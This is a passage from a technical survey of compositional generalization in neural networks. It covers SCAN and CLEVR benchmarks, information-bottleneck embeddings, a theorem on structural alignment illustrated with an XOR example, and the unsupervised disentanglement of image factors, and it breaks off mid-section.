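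The transformer's design still mattered. Its attention ran in both directions between the command and the grid, and without this its accuracy on yellow squares fell from 99.9% to 31.4%. It also needed a lot of data for such a small world. On most tests, accuracy dropped considerably with less than about 40% of the 360,000 training examples. When Qiu and colleagues then added commands about one object's position relative to another, the transformer scored 49.5% on targets to the south-west of a reference object, while a version without the two-way attention scored 87.1%.

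### The cost of a supplied layout

The best results here came from divisions that a designer supplied, as in the linear networks of Jarvis and colleagues. Ruis and Lake list their task-specific design as a weakness. According to Bahdanau and colleagues, the two 2017 systems that learned to predict layouts needed several thousand correct layouts first.

Learning to translate questions into layouts brings back the original difficulty of generalizing systematically. In Rahimi and colleagues' experiments, the gap between learned and supplied layouts widened as the number of training questions grew, so predicting the layout had become the main obstacle. Their first predictor treated "filter for grey" as a single instruction and did poorly on new combinations. Following Madan's work on separate networks, they split the predictor into one stream for the operation ("filter") and another for its argument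 ("grey"), which increased correct predictions by more than 40%.

Modern vision-language models need no explicit layout, but there is little evidence of how well they do on these tests. MiniGPT-v2, a 2023 model, answered 34.9% of Rahimi and colleagues' held-out two-relation questions correctly without further training. After training on the biased questions, it reached 70.9%, while MAC reached 29.2% and Vector-NMN 36.7%. Pretraining evidently helped, but MiniGPT-v2 is far weaker than current models, and no developer appears to have published scores for a 2025 or 2026 vision-language model on SQOOP, CLEVR-CoGenT or gSCAN. Such scores would also be hard to interpret, because nobody can be sure which combinations were missing from a model's pretraining data.

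Recent work on smaller models suggests that the difficulty with images persists. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for multimodal models, reports that many models that scored near the maximum on CLEVR did substantially worse on CoGenT, and that later methods reduced but did not eliminate the failures. In *Disentanglement-Based Equivariant Learning for Compositional VQA*, Du, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a network to keep the concepts in an image and question separate, and also trained it on altered combinations of them. The network beat the best previous method on CoGenT by 1.5%.

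Image classifiers trained on CLEVR scenes can also vary widely from run to run. In Camposampiero and colleagues' experiments, ResNet-18 averaged 94.3% on held-out combinations and the much deeper ResNet-152 averaged 33.3%. ConvNeXt-Tiny, another convolutional network, averaged 66.67% with a standard error of 33.33 points, as three runs scoring 100%, 100% and 0% would.

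## Two noise-limited representations of each word in SCAN

A SCAN command arrives already divided into words, so a network doesn't have to find the units itself. That leaves two parts of Li's proposal to test on SCAN: separate processing for separate factors, and a bottleneck. Li and three co-authors had combined them in 2019, three years before Li wrote the proposal down. Their network got nearly every new command right, but it got most of them wrong with the separation alone.

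### The jump task

SCAN has thirteen words. Four name actions ("jump", "run", "walk" and "look"), and the others specify how to turn, how often to act and in what order. The correct response to a command is a sequence of symbols. "Jump twice" gives JUMP JUMP, "jump left" gives LTURN JUMP, and in a command with "after", the actions for the second half come first. The grammar allows 34 basic phrases, such as "walk" or "run around left". Each can stand alone or take "twice" or "thrice", which makes 102 phrases. Joining any two of these with "and" or "after" adds 2 × 102², for a total of 20,910 commands.

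In the jump task, the training set contains all 13,203 commands without "jump", plus the one-word command "jump", repeated until it makes up a tenth of the examples. The test set contains the other 7,706 commands, such as "jump twice after look". A response counts as correct only if the whole sequence matches the target.

The simple rule that a command of more than one word never produces JUMP fits every training example but is wrong about every test command. This is spurious influence again, because the length of the command affects which action the network predicts. The rule is not an unreasonable inference. Russin, Jo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* that someone who had seen only the training data might well conclude that "jump twice" is not a valid sentence.

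### Two embeddings for each word

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions*, treat a response as having two factors: which actions it contains (Y₁) and their order (Y₂). They assume that each depends on its own part of the information in the command, X₁ or X₂, so that

P(Y₁, Y₂ | X₁, X₂) = P(Y₁ | X₁) · P(Y₂ | X₂).

If the network learns both probabilities on the right well, their product should stay high for a pair that never occurred in training. But the data don't label X₁ and X₂. The word "jump" tells the network both which action to output and that an action word stands at this point in the command. The method separates the two kinds of information in five steps:

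1. Each word xᵢ gets two embeddings, which are learned lists of eight numbers. The action embedding is pᵢ = Emb_p(xᵢ) and the order embedding is fᵢ = Emb_f(xᵢ).
2. During training, the network adds Gaussian noise to both: p′ = p + αε_p and f′ = f + αε_f. The weight α is 1 in training and 0 in the test.
3. A recurrent network reads only the order embeddings. For each output step j, it gives every word in the command a score, and these scores bⱼ become an attention map aⱼ = softmax(bⱼ), a set of weights that add up to 1.
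4. The attention map picks from the action embeddings: vⱼ = Σᵢ aⱼᵢ p′ᵢ.
5. A single layer turns vⱼ into probabilities for the next symbol, ŷⱼ = softmax(f_predict(vⱼ)). The response stops when the most probable symbol is the end marker.

Training minimizes the prediction error plus a penalty on the size of the embeddings:

L = Σⱼ CrossEntropy(yⱼ, ŷⱼ) + λ · (L₂(p) + L₂(f)), with λ = 0.01.

Limiting the information in the embeddings requires both the noise and the penalty. The network could make its embeddings so large that the noise no longer mattered if there were no penalty, and it could shrink them without losing any information if there were no noise. The noise and penalty together form a Gaussian channel, which carries at most ½ log₂(1 + P/N) bits per number, where P is the average squared size of the signal and N is the variance of the noise. Eight numbers therefore carry at most 4 bits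 if P equals N, and at most 0.55 bits if P is a tenth of N.

Telling two words apart therefore adds a penalty, and an embedding keeps a distinction only if it reduces the prediction error by more than that penalty. The order embeddings must distinguish "twice" from "thrice", because the responses differ in length. They don't need to distinguish "jump" from "walk", and giving both the same code lowers the penalty. Once the two words share a code, every pattern the network learned for "walk" also works for "jump". Li later proved that all four action words end up with the same order embedding in an idealized version of this network.

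Take "jump twice after look". The order part in effect receives "action, twice, after, action", which it knows from commands such as "run twice after look". Ideally, its attention maps are:

| Output step | jump | twice | after | look | end marker | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | LOOK |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | JUMP |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | JUMP |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | end |

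The maps that Li and colleagues plotted for two longer commands had this form.

The action can also reach the order part through feedback from the decoder's output. A recurrent decoder normally receives the symbol it has just produced as input for the next step. In the jump training data the end marker always follows JUMP, so a decoder with this feedback could learn to stop there. Li and colleagues removed the feedback.

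### Results with and without the bottleneck

The full method averaged 98.8% on the jump task over five runs. The best earlier method in the comparison, a pointer network, scored 14.0%, and Lake and Baroni's best network for this task scored 1.2%. The comparison omits a convolutional network from the same year, which Russin and colleagues list at 69.2%.

On a similar task that held out the phrase "turn left", the new method scored 99.7% and the best earlier method scored 92.0%. This task is easier because "turn" and "left" both occur in other training commands, such as "turn right" and "run left".

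Li and colleagues then removed parts of the method. The table gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation in per cent.

| Version | Jump | Turn left |
|---|---|---|
| full method | 98.8 ± 1.4 | 99.7 ± 0.4 |
| one representation instead of two | 63.4 ± 36.3 | 55.7 ± 31.5 |
| no limit on the action embeddings | 79.8 ± 11.3 | 99.9 ± 0.1 |
| no limit on the order embeddings | 29.5 ± 36.3 | 99.6 ± 1.0 |
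| no limit on either | 14.1 ± 23.2 | 64.0 ± 40.0 |
| previous output fed back to the decoder | 68.8 ± 15.0 | 50.3 ± 48.8 |

With two embeddings and no limit on either, accuracy on the jump task was 14.1%, practically the same as the pointer network's, so splitting the representation achieved very little by itself. The reason is the same as for images. Both embeddings receive the whole input, so the order embedding can still encode that the word is "jump". Training shapes that encoding only through the one-word command, and nothing makes it work in longer commands.

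The limit on the order embeddings mattered more than the limit on the action embeddings, which makes sense because the false rule depends on the word's identity affecting the order. A single representation did better than two unlimited ones, so the bottleneck may help more than the split on this task. The ranking of the weaker versions is uncertain because each had only five runs, with standard deviations above 20 points, but the full method's lead over them on the jump task is much clearer.

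### Words that carry both kinds of information

In SCAN, most words affect either the choice of action or the order, so Li and colleagues made another dataset, SCAN-ADJ, in which adjectives affect both. "Push blue metal small cube" must become PUSH CUBE SMALL BLUE METAL, with size, colour and material in that order however the command arranges them. The network must represent that "metal" is a material to put it in the right place, and which material it is to output the right symbol. "Rubber" occurred in training only in "push small yellow rubber sphere". The method got all 1,151 test commands right in every run, while a standard LSTM averaged 2.1%.

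They also tried a small translation task in which the invented word "daxy" appeared in training only in "I am daxy". The number of correct French sentences rose from one to five out of eight, and the other three were acceptable translations that used "vous" where the reference had "tu".

### Longer sequences and "around right"

The method made no progress on SCAN's length task, where test responses are longer than any in training. It scored 20.3%, compared with 20.8% for Lake and Baroni's best network. Li and colleagues consider this task outside the scope of their method, because it requires new syntax rather than a new word in a familiar pattern. The sequence of attention maps stays the same when "jump" replaces "walk", but a longer response needs a sequence that the order part has never produced, and the method doesn't divide the order into smaller familiar pieces.

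A test with made-up words and only 14 training examples, which Lake and colleagues had designed for people, shows the same limit. On the eight test commands that put a known word in a new place, the network scored 95.0% and people 82.8%. On all ten commands, the network scored 76.0% and people 84.3%. The network must have failed the other two commands, which required new syntax, in every run, because 95% of eight is 7.6, and 7.6 out of ten is 76%.

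The results for "around right" are mixed. The command "walk around right" means turning right and walking, four times. As *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) explains, training includes commands such as "jump around left" and "walk right", so the network must learn that "left" and "right" are symmetric. The method averaged 83.2%, compared with 2.5% for an LSTM, but its standard deviation was 13.2 points. For this task, Li and colleagues also used embeddings of 128 numbers instead of eight, a tenth of the noise and ten times the penalty. The right strength for the bottleneck evidently depends on the task, so researchers have to tune it.

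A more basic limitation is that the designers supplied the division into action and order. They knew that every output symbol in SCAN comes from one word of the command, and that the other words only determine when it appears. But in ordinary translation, the right output for a word often depends on its neighbours. "Bank" has different translations in "river bank" and "savings bank", so an embedding of the word alone can't determine which is right.

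### Separating syntax from semantics

Russin and colleagues independently built a similar network in the same year, which they call Syntactic Attention. They took the idea from neuroscience, where one hypothesis is that partly separate brain systems process syntax and semantics. Each word has a meaning vector mⱼ = W_m xⱼ that contains nothing about the rest of the sentence. A recurrent network reads the sentence in both directions and gives each position a syntax vector made from the words before and after it:

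hⱼ = [h→ⱼ₋₁ ; h←ⱼ₊₁].

The decoder compares its current state sᵢ with these vectors hⱼ to get attention weights αᵢⱼ, which are proportional to exp(sᵢ · hⱼ). It then predicts the action from the weighted sum of the meanings, dᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ mⱼ.

The syntax vector for "jump" thus leaves out "jump" itself, which is a kind of bottleneck. But "jump" can still influence the syntax vectors of its neighbours, such as "twice" in "jump twice". The network uses dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, but has no size penalty or Gaussian noise to limit this influence.

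The table compares mean accuracy on the same SCAN tasks, in per cent.

| Held-out material | Li and colleagues | Russin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| "jump" in longer commands | 98.8 ± 1.4 | 78.4 (median 91.0) |
| "turn left" in longer commands | 99.7 ± 0.4 | 99.9 ± 0.2 |
| action with "right" | 99.7 ± 0.5 | 99.1 ± 1.8 |
| action with "opposite right" | 89.3 ± 5.5 | 10.5 ± 8.8 |
| action with "around right" | 83.2 ± 13.2 | 28.9 ± 34.8 |
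| longer responses | 20.3 ± 1.1 | 15.2 ± 0.7 |

On the jump task, Russin and colleagues' network averaged 91.1% over the first five runs. When they then ran it 25 times, it was usually almost perfect but sometimes failed completely. The two designs differ in size, training and bottleneck, so the table can't isolate the bottleneck's effect. Still, one would expect the large gaps on "opposite right" and "around right" if a limited order code makes "left" and "right" interchangeable and an unlimited one doesn't.

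A few more training examples could also make up for the missing limit. When the training set included two random longer commands with "jump", Syntactic Attention averaged 99.997% accuracy. A recurrent network with ordinary attention needed 32 such commands to reach 99.6%.

### Why attention helps, and when it doesn't

In both designs, the part that chooses the symbol receives only what the attention map selects. If the map puts all its weight on "jump" in a new sentence, that part receives the embedding of "jump", exactly as it did for the one-word command in training. But Li warns in the 2022 survey that attention doesn't guarantee independence between factors, because it selects different inputs for each example instead of fixing which variables may affect which outputs.

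The selected vector must also contain no information about the rest of the sentence. In an ordinary recurrent network with attention, the encoder has already mixed each word with its neighbours, so the vector for "jump" in "jump twice" differs from the vector for "jump" alone. One such network scored 12.5% on the jump task. Russin and colleagues tested this by letting a recurrent network process the meaning vectors too, and mean accuracy fell to 42.3%. When they instead let the syntax vectors contribute directly to the choice of action, mean accuracy stayed at 88.7%. They suggest that the network largely ignored this extra input because the meaning vectors were easier to use. Some mixing of the two streams is apparently harmless as long as the network still has a vector for each word that is unaffected by its neighbours.

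### SCAN in 2025 and 2026

A plain transformer trained on SCAN alone still fails the jump task. In *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization*, Noviello, Beger and colleagues (2025) trained one that scored 99.85% on a random split, 0.40% on the jump task and 13.58% on longer sequences. Transformers use attention in every layer, but each layer also mixes information from different words.

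Noviello and colleagues' system, MIRAGE, exceeded 99% on every split, including length, without any training on SCAN commands. It receives the rules of the grammar with their priorities, and a transformer trained on random grammars applies them one level at a time. The 2019 methods lacked this division into steps, but it depends on having the right rules. When they introduced small errors in the locations each rule specifies for its arguments, accuracy on the full dataset fell from 99.59% to 0.065%.

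Pretraining doesn't remove the difficulty either, at least in fairly small models. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned two language models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The models scored 69.0% and 78.1% on "turn left", and 11.9% and 18.4% on longer sequences. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the complete response raised the best scores to 79.1% and 23.4%. Li and colleagues' network, which used eight-number embeddings, had done better on "turn left" seven years earlier. Fu and Liu's experiments don't show how well the much stronger models of late 2026 would do, particularly if they worked through each command in steps.

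Some researchers now prefer harder splits, in which the combinations in training and test differ as much as possible. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) reports that GECA, a method that creates extra training examples by swapping sentence fragments, scores 82% on "jump" and "around right" but less than 52% on the harder splits.

Lake and Baroni's 2023 method trains a network on many small artificial languages instead of one, and the network must infer the rules of each new language from 14 examples. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, repeated the training and got 95.2% on the standard test. But only one of the 200 test languages contained a form of rule that was absent from training. When they lengthened the commands from two words to eight, still within the training range, accuracy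 fell from 98.4% to 64.5%. Accuracy was 0% for one simple form of rule that training had never included. As with the 2019 methods, the network could put new words into familiar patterns but had much more trouble with the patterns themselves.

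## A proved condition for generalizing to new combinations

Li and colleagues' SCAN network needed both a particular structure and a limit on the information in each word's embeddings. A theorem that Li first posted in May 2025, and has since revised, gives a general reason for needing both. It states an exact condition under which a network that is right on its training data is also right on every new combination. The network's computation must have the same structure as the task, and each part must pass on only the information that later parts need about the training data. The current proof has passed a check in Lean 4, a program that verifies each step of a proof.

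### Components and reference graphs

Li describes a network as a set of components. Each component is a deterministic function, usually a small subnetwork, that computes one new value from existing ones. The values form a graph that starts with the parts of the input and ends with the answer. Below, h stands for an intermediate value, and h(A) for that value in example A.

The theorem compares the network with a reference graph, which computes the answer through intermediate values z. The reference graph must answer all training and test examples correctly, and every set of inputs that one of its components receives in the test must also have reached that component in training. The graph only has to exist, so the data doesn't need labels for z.

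The condition has three parts:

1. Structural alignment: the network has the same components and connections as the reference graph, so each h corresponds to one z.
2. Unambiguous representation: for any training examples A and C, if h(A) = h(C), then z(A) = z(C). The network never uses one code for two values that the reference graph distinguishes.
3. Minimized representation: h takes as few different values on the training data as possible, which is the same number as z takes.

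If h is both unambiguous and minimized, it is z with its values relabeled. According to the theorem, correct training answers guarantee correct test answers if and only if all three parts hold for some reference graph.

### An example with three bits

Li's example has three input bits and the answer y = x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃. The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or" (XOR), which gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they are the same. The reference graph computes z = x₁ ⊕ x₂ and then y = z ⊕ x₃. Apart from the choice of labels, which makes no difference, the data are:

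| Row | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | z | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| training a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| training b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| training c | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| training d | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| training e | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| training f | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| test 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| test 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network has one component that turns x₁ and x₂ into h, and another that turns h and x₃ into the answer. Neither component receives z. Rows a and e have the same x₁ and x₂, so they have the same h. Rows b and f also share an h for the same reason. When two rows have the same x₃ but different answers, their values of h must differ, because the second component's only other input is x₃. Rows a and b are such a pair, so h needs at least two values.

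If h has only two values, the training data determine which rows share a value. Row c must differ from row e, so it shares a value with b and f. Row d must differ from row f, so it shares a value with a and e. These are the groups with z = 1 and z = 0. In the first test row, the output component therefore receives the same input as in row b and gives the correct answer, 1. The second test row works the same way, with row a in place of row b.

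A network could also fit the training data with four values of h, one for each combination of the first two bits. This code would be unambiguous but not minimized. The value for (1, 0) would occur in training only with x₃ = 1, so the training data would not determine the answer for (1, 0) with x₃ = 0.

The training data are ambiguous if they omit rows e and f. In the remaining four rows, x₁ always equals x₃, so the answer always equals x₂. A network can fit these rows by making h a copy of x₂, which takes only two values. But rows a and c then share a code even though their values of z differ, and the network gets both test answers wrong.

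Over 25 runs, Li's full network scored 100% on the test. An ordinary network given all three bits at once scored 0%, as did each version of the full network that lacked one part of the condition. Guessing would score 50%. The ordinary and incomplete networks probably scored 0% because changing one bit always reverses the answer. Each test row differs by one bit from two training rows, so a network that copies the answer of the nearest training row is always wrong. With only two test rows, the experiment can't show how well the method would work on larger problems, and Li presents it as an illustration of the theorem.

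### Why the condition is sufficient

The proof that the condition is sufficient goes through a test example step by step, from its inputs to its answer. At each step, it shows that the network's value and the matching reference value also occurred together in training. This is immediate for the input parts, because the network and the reference graph start from the same values.

Take a later component in test example B. By the definition of a reference graph, some training example A gave the matching reference component the same inputs. The network's own inputs could still differ, because its codes might record something extra about the examples they came from. The one-to-one match between h and z rules this out. Equal values of z have equal codes in training, and by the previous step the test example uses those same codes. The component therefore receives the same inputs in B as in A and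 produces the same output. If ŷ is the network's answer and y the correct one, the last step gives

ŷ(B) = ŷ(A) = y(A) = y(B).

### Why the condition is necessary

Li's proof of necessity is much shorter, but it needs the extra assumption that in a network that generalizes, every component's test inputs already occurred in training. Such a network gives correct answers throughout and has no new component inputs, so it meets both requirements for a reference graph and can serve as its own reference. Its structure then matches the reference's and h equals z, so all three parts of the condition hold.

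Any network that generalizes in Li's sense supplies a suitable structure itself, so the necessity result doesn't show that a network must follow the structure a person would see in the task. In the XOR example, a network that combined x₂ and x₃ first would also meet the condition on the same six rows, but one that combined x₁ and x₃ first would not, because training never pairs x₁ = 1 with x₃ = 0. Whether a structure is suitable therefore depends on the training data as well as the task.

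The theorem is also all-or-nothing, so it doesn't predict how often a network will be right if its codes are nearly minimal. The leakage bound of Karuturi and colleagues covers such cases. They also prove that limiting leakage during training reduces the number of examples needed by a factor equal to the number of basic elements in the vocabulary.

### How noise and a penalty remove information

A designer can choose the network's structure, but training determines its codes. To make them minimal, Li uses the noise and size penalty from the SCAN network. If the noise has variance α and the penalty is β‖h‖², each number in h can carry at most

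C = ½ log₂(1 + P/α) bits,

where P is the number's average squared size.

Suppose the six XOR training rows are equally common. A code with four values, one for each pair of first bits, has an entropy, or average information, of 1.92 bits. Merging (1, 0) with (0, 1), and (1, 1) with (0, 0), leaves two equally common values and lowers the entropy to 1 bit. Merging two values of a code always lowers its entropy, so an unambiguous code with the lowest possible entropy also has the fewest values.

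If h were a single number and α were 0.01, as in Li's experiment, P would have to be at least 3α, or 0.03, to carry 1 bit and at least 13.3α, or 0.13, to carry 1.92 bits. Encoding a distinction that doesn't improve any training answer would therefore more than quadruple the minimum penalty. If h had 64 numbers, as Li's layers do, the minimum total squared size would be 1.4α for 1 bit and 2.7α for 1.92 bits. The formula assumes the best possible coding, so a real network would need larger values.

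If h carries less than 1 bit, it can't reliably distinguish the two values of z, which causes errors even in training. With too little compression, h can keep the four-valued code, and the output component can then be spuriously influenced by the difference between (0, 1) and (1, 0), which have the same z. Li argues that ordinary training also compresses codes to some extent, because later components learn faster from less varied inputs. In the XOR example, this compression was not enough without the noise and penalty.

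The guarantee for this method holds only if every component reaches minimum entropy, and Li doesn't prove that gradient descent will achieve this. In the XOR task, the method succeeded with all nine combinations of α and β that Li tried, with each value between 0.001 and 0.1. On SCAN, the right strength varied between tasks.

Li relies on a computer search to prove that minimum entropy gives the four action words in the SCAN jump task the same order code. One assignment gives the thirteen words only four order codes, with "jump", "run", "walk", "look", "left", "right" and "around" sharing one. The search found no assignment with equal or lower entropy that fits the training data and gives the action words different codes. Li also assumes that each attention map selects exactly one word, which a real network only approximates.

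### Can a component handle new inputs?

Li's assumption that components can't handle new inputs is the most debatable part of the theorem. Li argues that because networks compress their inputs, a trained network tends to map an unfamiliar input to a familiar one as early as possible. In the XOR task, it might do this before combining x₁ and x₂, and so lose x₃ while the output component still needs it. Li grants that there may be exceptions.

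Some evidence supports the assumption. In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on tasks with the same structure as Li's example, t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃). Each variable had 50 possible values, and f₁ and f₂ were random tables. When a test example required a table entry that training had never used, accuracy stayed at chance, about 1 in 50, however long training continued. But no learner could do better, because the entries of a random table give no information about each other.

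A component with a regular form can handle inputs it has never received. Ahuja and Mansouri (2024), in *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization*, prove this for networks that compute

ω(ψ(x₁) + ψ(x₂) + …),

where ψ processes each item and ω turns the sum into the answer. In the simplest version, ω is a single layer with an invertible activation function, the correct rule has the same form, and each item takes every possible value somewhere in training. Any network of this form that minimizes the training error then gives correct answers for all new combinations and for longer sequences.

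They illustrate training on limited combinations with pairs of numbers between 0 and 1 for which |x₁ − ½| + |x₂ − ½| ≤ ½. Each number takes every value in its range, but the sum never exceeds 1.5. Suppose ψ leaves the numbers unchanged. For the new pair 0.9 and 0.9, ω receives their sum, 1.8, which it never saw in training. Its output can still be correct because the form of ω and its behaviour on smaller sums determine its behaviour on larger ones. This contradicts Li's assumption if "component" includes ω and the assumption applies to the exact value of its input.

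The guarantee depends on the restricted form. Ahuja and Mansouri point out that a network that can represent any function of this general type could achieve zero training error by matching the correct rule on the training data, but add a constant to the rule's output everywhere else.

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, restrict the network by fixing the rule that combines its components. Their network draws pictures of two simple shapes. One component draws each shape from its position, size, colour and type, and the fixed rule lays one drawing over the other. In training, one shape stayed nearly fixed while the other varied, and the test covered all combinations. R² is 1 for perfect pictures and below 0 for pictures that are less accurate than a constant average picture. A single network scored 0.948 on familiar combinations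 and −0.500 on the full range. The network with separate components scored 0.957 and 0.951 on the same tests.

The fixed rule had nothing to learn, so it could handle pairs of drawings that had never occurred together. Wiedemer and colleagues prove that such a network generalizes if training includes every value of each component and shows enough of each component to reconstruct it. For example, every part of the rear shape must be visible in some picture. When the two shapes overlapped too much in training, the score fell to 0.589. But a version with transparent drawings scored 0.979 without meeting the visibility condition, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

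Li regards both sets of results as broadly consistent with the theorem, suggesting that the structure comes from the architecture and the codes come from varied data and limited capacity. This explanation fits the separate drawing components well, but it doesn't explain how ω can be correct for a sum of 1.8. Li also gives a second version of the theorem, which defines generalization to include having no new component inputs. This version no longer needs the assumption, but it excludes networks that succeed on new component inputs without showing that they can't exist.

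### Finding the structure

The sufficiency result is more useful to a designer, but it requires a structure that matches some reference graph. Li accepts that this takes prior knowledge, either in the architecture or in a method for inferring the structure from data. The fully split linear network of Jarvis and colleagues has such a structure by design. For COGS, a test of turning English sentences into logical formulas, Li discusses a system that takes its structure from a grammar and a parser. A designer still has to analyze each task and dataset separately to check that a representation will be unambiguous.

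Ordinary networks can sometimes find the structure without this help. The transformer in Chang and colleagues' experiments had no separate component for f₁, but with enough data it learned to represent pairs (x₁, x₂) with the same hidden value in similar ways, and it answered new combinations correctly. It could learn this because two such pairs gave the same answer whenever they appeared with the same x₃. It generalized sooner when the training data showed this match for more values of x₃. In Li's XOR data, only x₃ = 1 shows that (0, 0) and (1, 1) are equivalent. One such value was usually not enough for the transformer, so the built-in structure and the bottleneck probably matter most when data are scarce.

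Chang and colleagues also calculated how much data this kind of learning takes. If each variable has n values and the learner needs k confirmations, the number of training examples must grow roughly as n^(2.5 − 0.5/k). The measured exponent was 2.26, close to the 2.25 that the formula gives for k = 2. The exponent stayed about the same from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, so larger models didn't need noticeably less data.

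The transformer did much worse when x₂ also affected the second step directly. Pairs with the same hidden value then reliably gave the same answers only if they also shared x₂, so the network learned separate codes for each x₂. After 36,000 passes through training data that covered most combinations, it reached 96% accuracy but still had no common code for the hidden value. Training the network to write out the hidden value first helped but did not fully solve the problem.

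Intermediate answers can supply the structure when the steps vary. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small transformers to apply sequences of two to six random one-to-one tables. On new sequences of the same length, models trained only on final answers scored 0%, while models that also learned to give the result of each step were almost perfect. With other functions, some models trained only on final answers scored 70% to 100%, but mainly because a familiar sequence had the same overall effect as the new one. For example, sorting a string and then finding its most common letter gives the same result as doing those steps in reverse order.

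Even the step-by-step models became less accurate as the positions of the functions in the test differed more from those in training. Li's condition depends only on whether a component's input occurred in training, but their accuracy also depended on how often a function had appeared in each position.

### Inputs that arrive in parts

Li's proof assumes that the input parts have exactly the same values in training and test. Bits and words meet this requirement, but images generally do not. If the whole picture of a blue triangle is one input part, the first component receives a picture that never occurred in training, and the theorem gives no guarantee. Individual pixel values recur, but a component that recognizes triangles needs many pixels at once, and their joint pattern is new. The theorem applies easily if the input has separate fields for colour and shape, but then the designer has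 already separated the factors. Neither the XOR example nor the SCAN analysis includes this separation, and the theorem provides no method for it.

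## Learning separate factors from images without labels

Researchers have tried to train networks to separate factors such as colour and shape using unlabelled images. The goal is a disentangled representation, an internal code in which a separate part represents each factor. To generalize systematically, a network must extract the factors from the pixels, and its later layers must then use them in combinations that never occurred in training. The second step is hard even when the experimenter supplies perfect factors.

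### The β-VAE

Most methods build on the variational autoencoder, or VAE, which learns to compress a picture and redraw it:

1. An encoder network describes the picture by a short list of numbers, the latents. It gives each latent a mean μ and a standard deviation σ.
2. The system draws a random value for each latent from the Gaussian distribution with that mean and standard deviation.
3. A decoder network redraws the picture from these values.

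Training minimizes

reconstruction error + β · Σ ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²),

where the sum runs over the latents. Each term measures how far a latent's distribution is from a standard Gaussian, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A latent that ignores the picture costs nothing. One that follows the picture closely, with σ = 0.1 and an average μ² of 1, costs about 2.3, which corresponds to 3.3 bits. An ordinary VAE has β = 1. The β-VAE uses a larger β, such as 8 or 12, so each bit must save more reconstruction error to be worth its cost. As in Li's SCAN network, noise and a penalty on size together form a bottleneck.

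The standard Gaussians in the penalty are independent of each other, so the hope was that independent factors would end up in separate latents.

### Why the pictures alone are not enough

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can guarantee this without assumptions about both the model and the data. Two factors are enough to show the problem. Let z₁ be an object's size and z₂ its hue, both measured from their averages, and let them be independent standard Gaussians. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new numbers:

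u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

u₁ and u₂ each have mean 0 and variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is ½(1 − 1) = 0, and because they are jointly Gaussian, they are independent. The pair (u₁, u₂) therefore has the same distribution as (z₁, z₂).

Now suppose that a decoder g draws the pictures from size and hue. A second decoder can undo the rotation first:

g′(u₁, u₂) = g((u₁ − u₂)/√2, (u₁ + u₂)/√2).

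The second code produces the same pictures as the first, equally often. But raising u₁ by 1 raises both size and hue by 0.71, so the second code thoroughly mixes the two factors. A learner that receives only pictures can't determine which code is the true one, however many pictures it receives.

The general theorem applies to any two or more independent factors whose joint distribution has a density. There are infinitely many ways to mix such factors so that every new number depends on every factor while the distribution stays the same. This is true even of uniform distributions, which a simple rotation would change.

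The theorem is about arbitrary data, so it doesn't rule out success on real images. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real images may have structure that leads some models to the right code. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six penalty strengths and 50 random starts on each of seven datasets. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random start.

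Some runs therefore did produce good codes, but mostly by luck. Identifying those runs takes labels, because the disentanglement scores compare the code with the true factors. Measures that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably identify the good runs. Settings that scored best on one dataset matched or beat a random choice on another only 59.3% of the time.

### What removes the ambiguity

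A small amount of labeled data can be enough to separate the factors. In the example, the unknown rotation is a single angle, so a few pictures with known sizes would determine it. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) reports that linear regression with 100 or 1,000 labels similarly realigned two mixed latents.

Pairs of pictures that differ in one factor also help, and they need no labels. If only the size changes, one number changes in the true code and two change in the rotated code. A model trained to change as few numbers as possible between the two pictures will therefore learn the true code. Successive frames of a video can supply such pairs.

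Limits on the decoder can have the same effect. Suppose z₁ sets the colour of the wall and z₂ the colour of the floor, and the designer lets each pixel depend on only one latent. This rules out the rotated code, in which each wall or floor pixel depends on both latents. The same limit would not work for a blue triangle, because its colour and shape affect the same pixels. The fixed drawing rule of Wiedemer and colleagues is another limit on the decoder.

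The remaining option is to use data from several environments that differ in how often the factor values occur. *Nonlinear Representation Learning in Deep Generative Models for Out-of-distribution Generation* (Aragam, Lyu and Yang, 2026) proves what can be achieved with such data. Its model starts from a base environment with *d* independent standard Gaussian factors. Each further environment raises the average of one factor by a known amount and leaves the others unchanged. With two factors and a shift of *a*, the three training environments have averages (0, 0), (*a*, 0) and (0, *a*).

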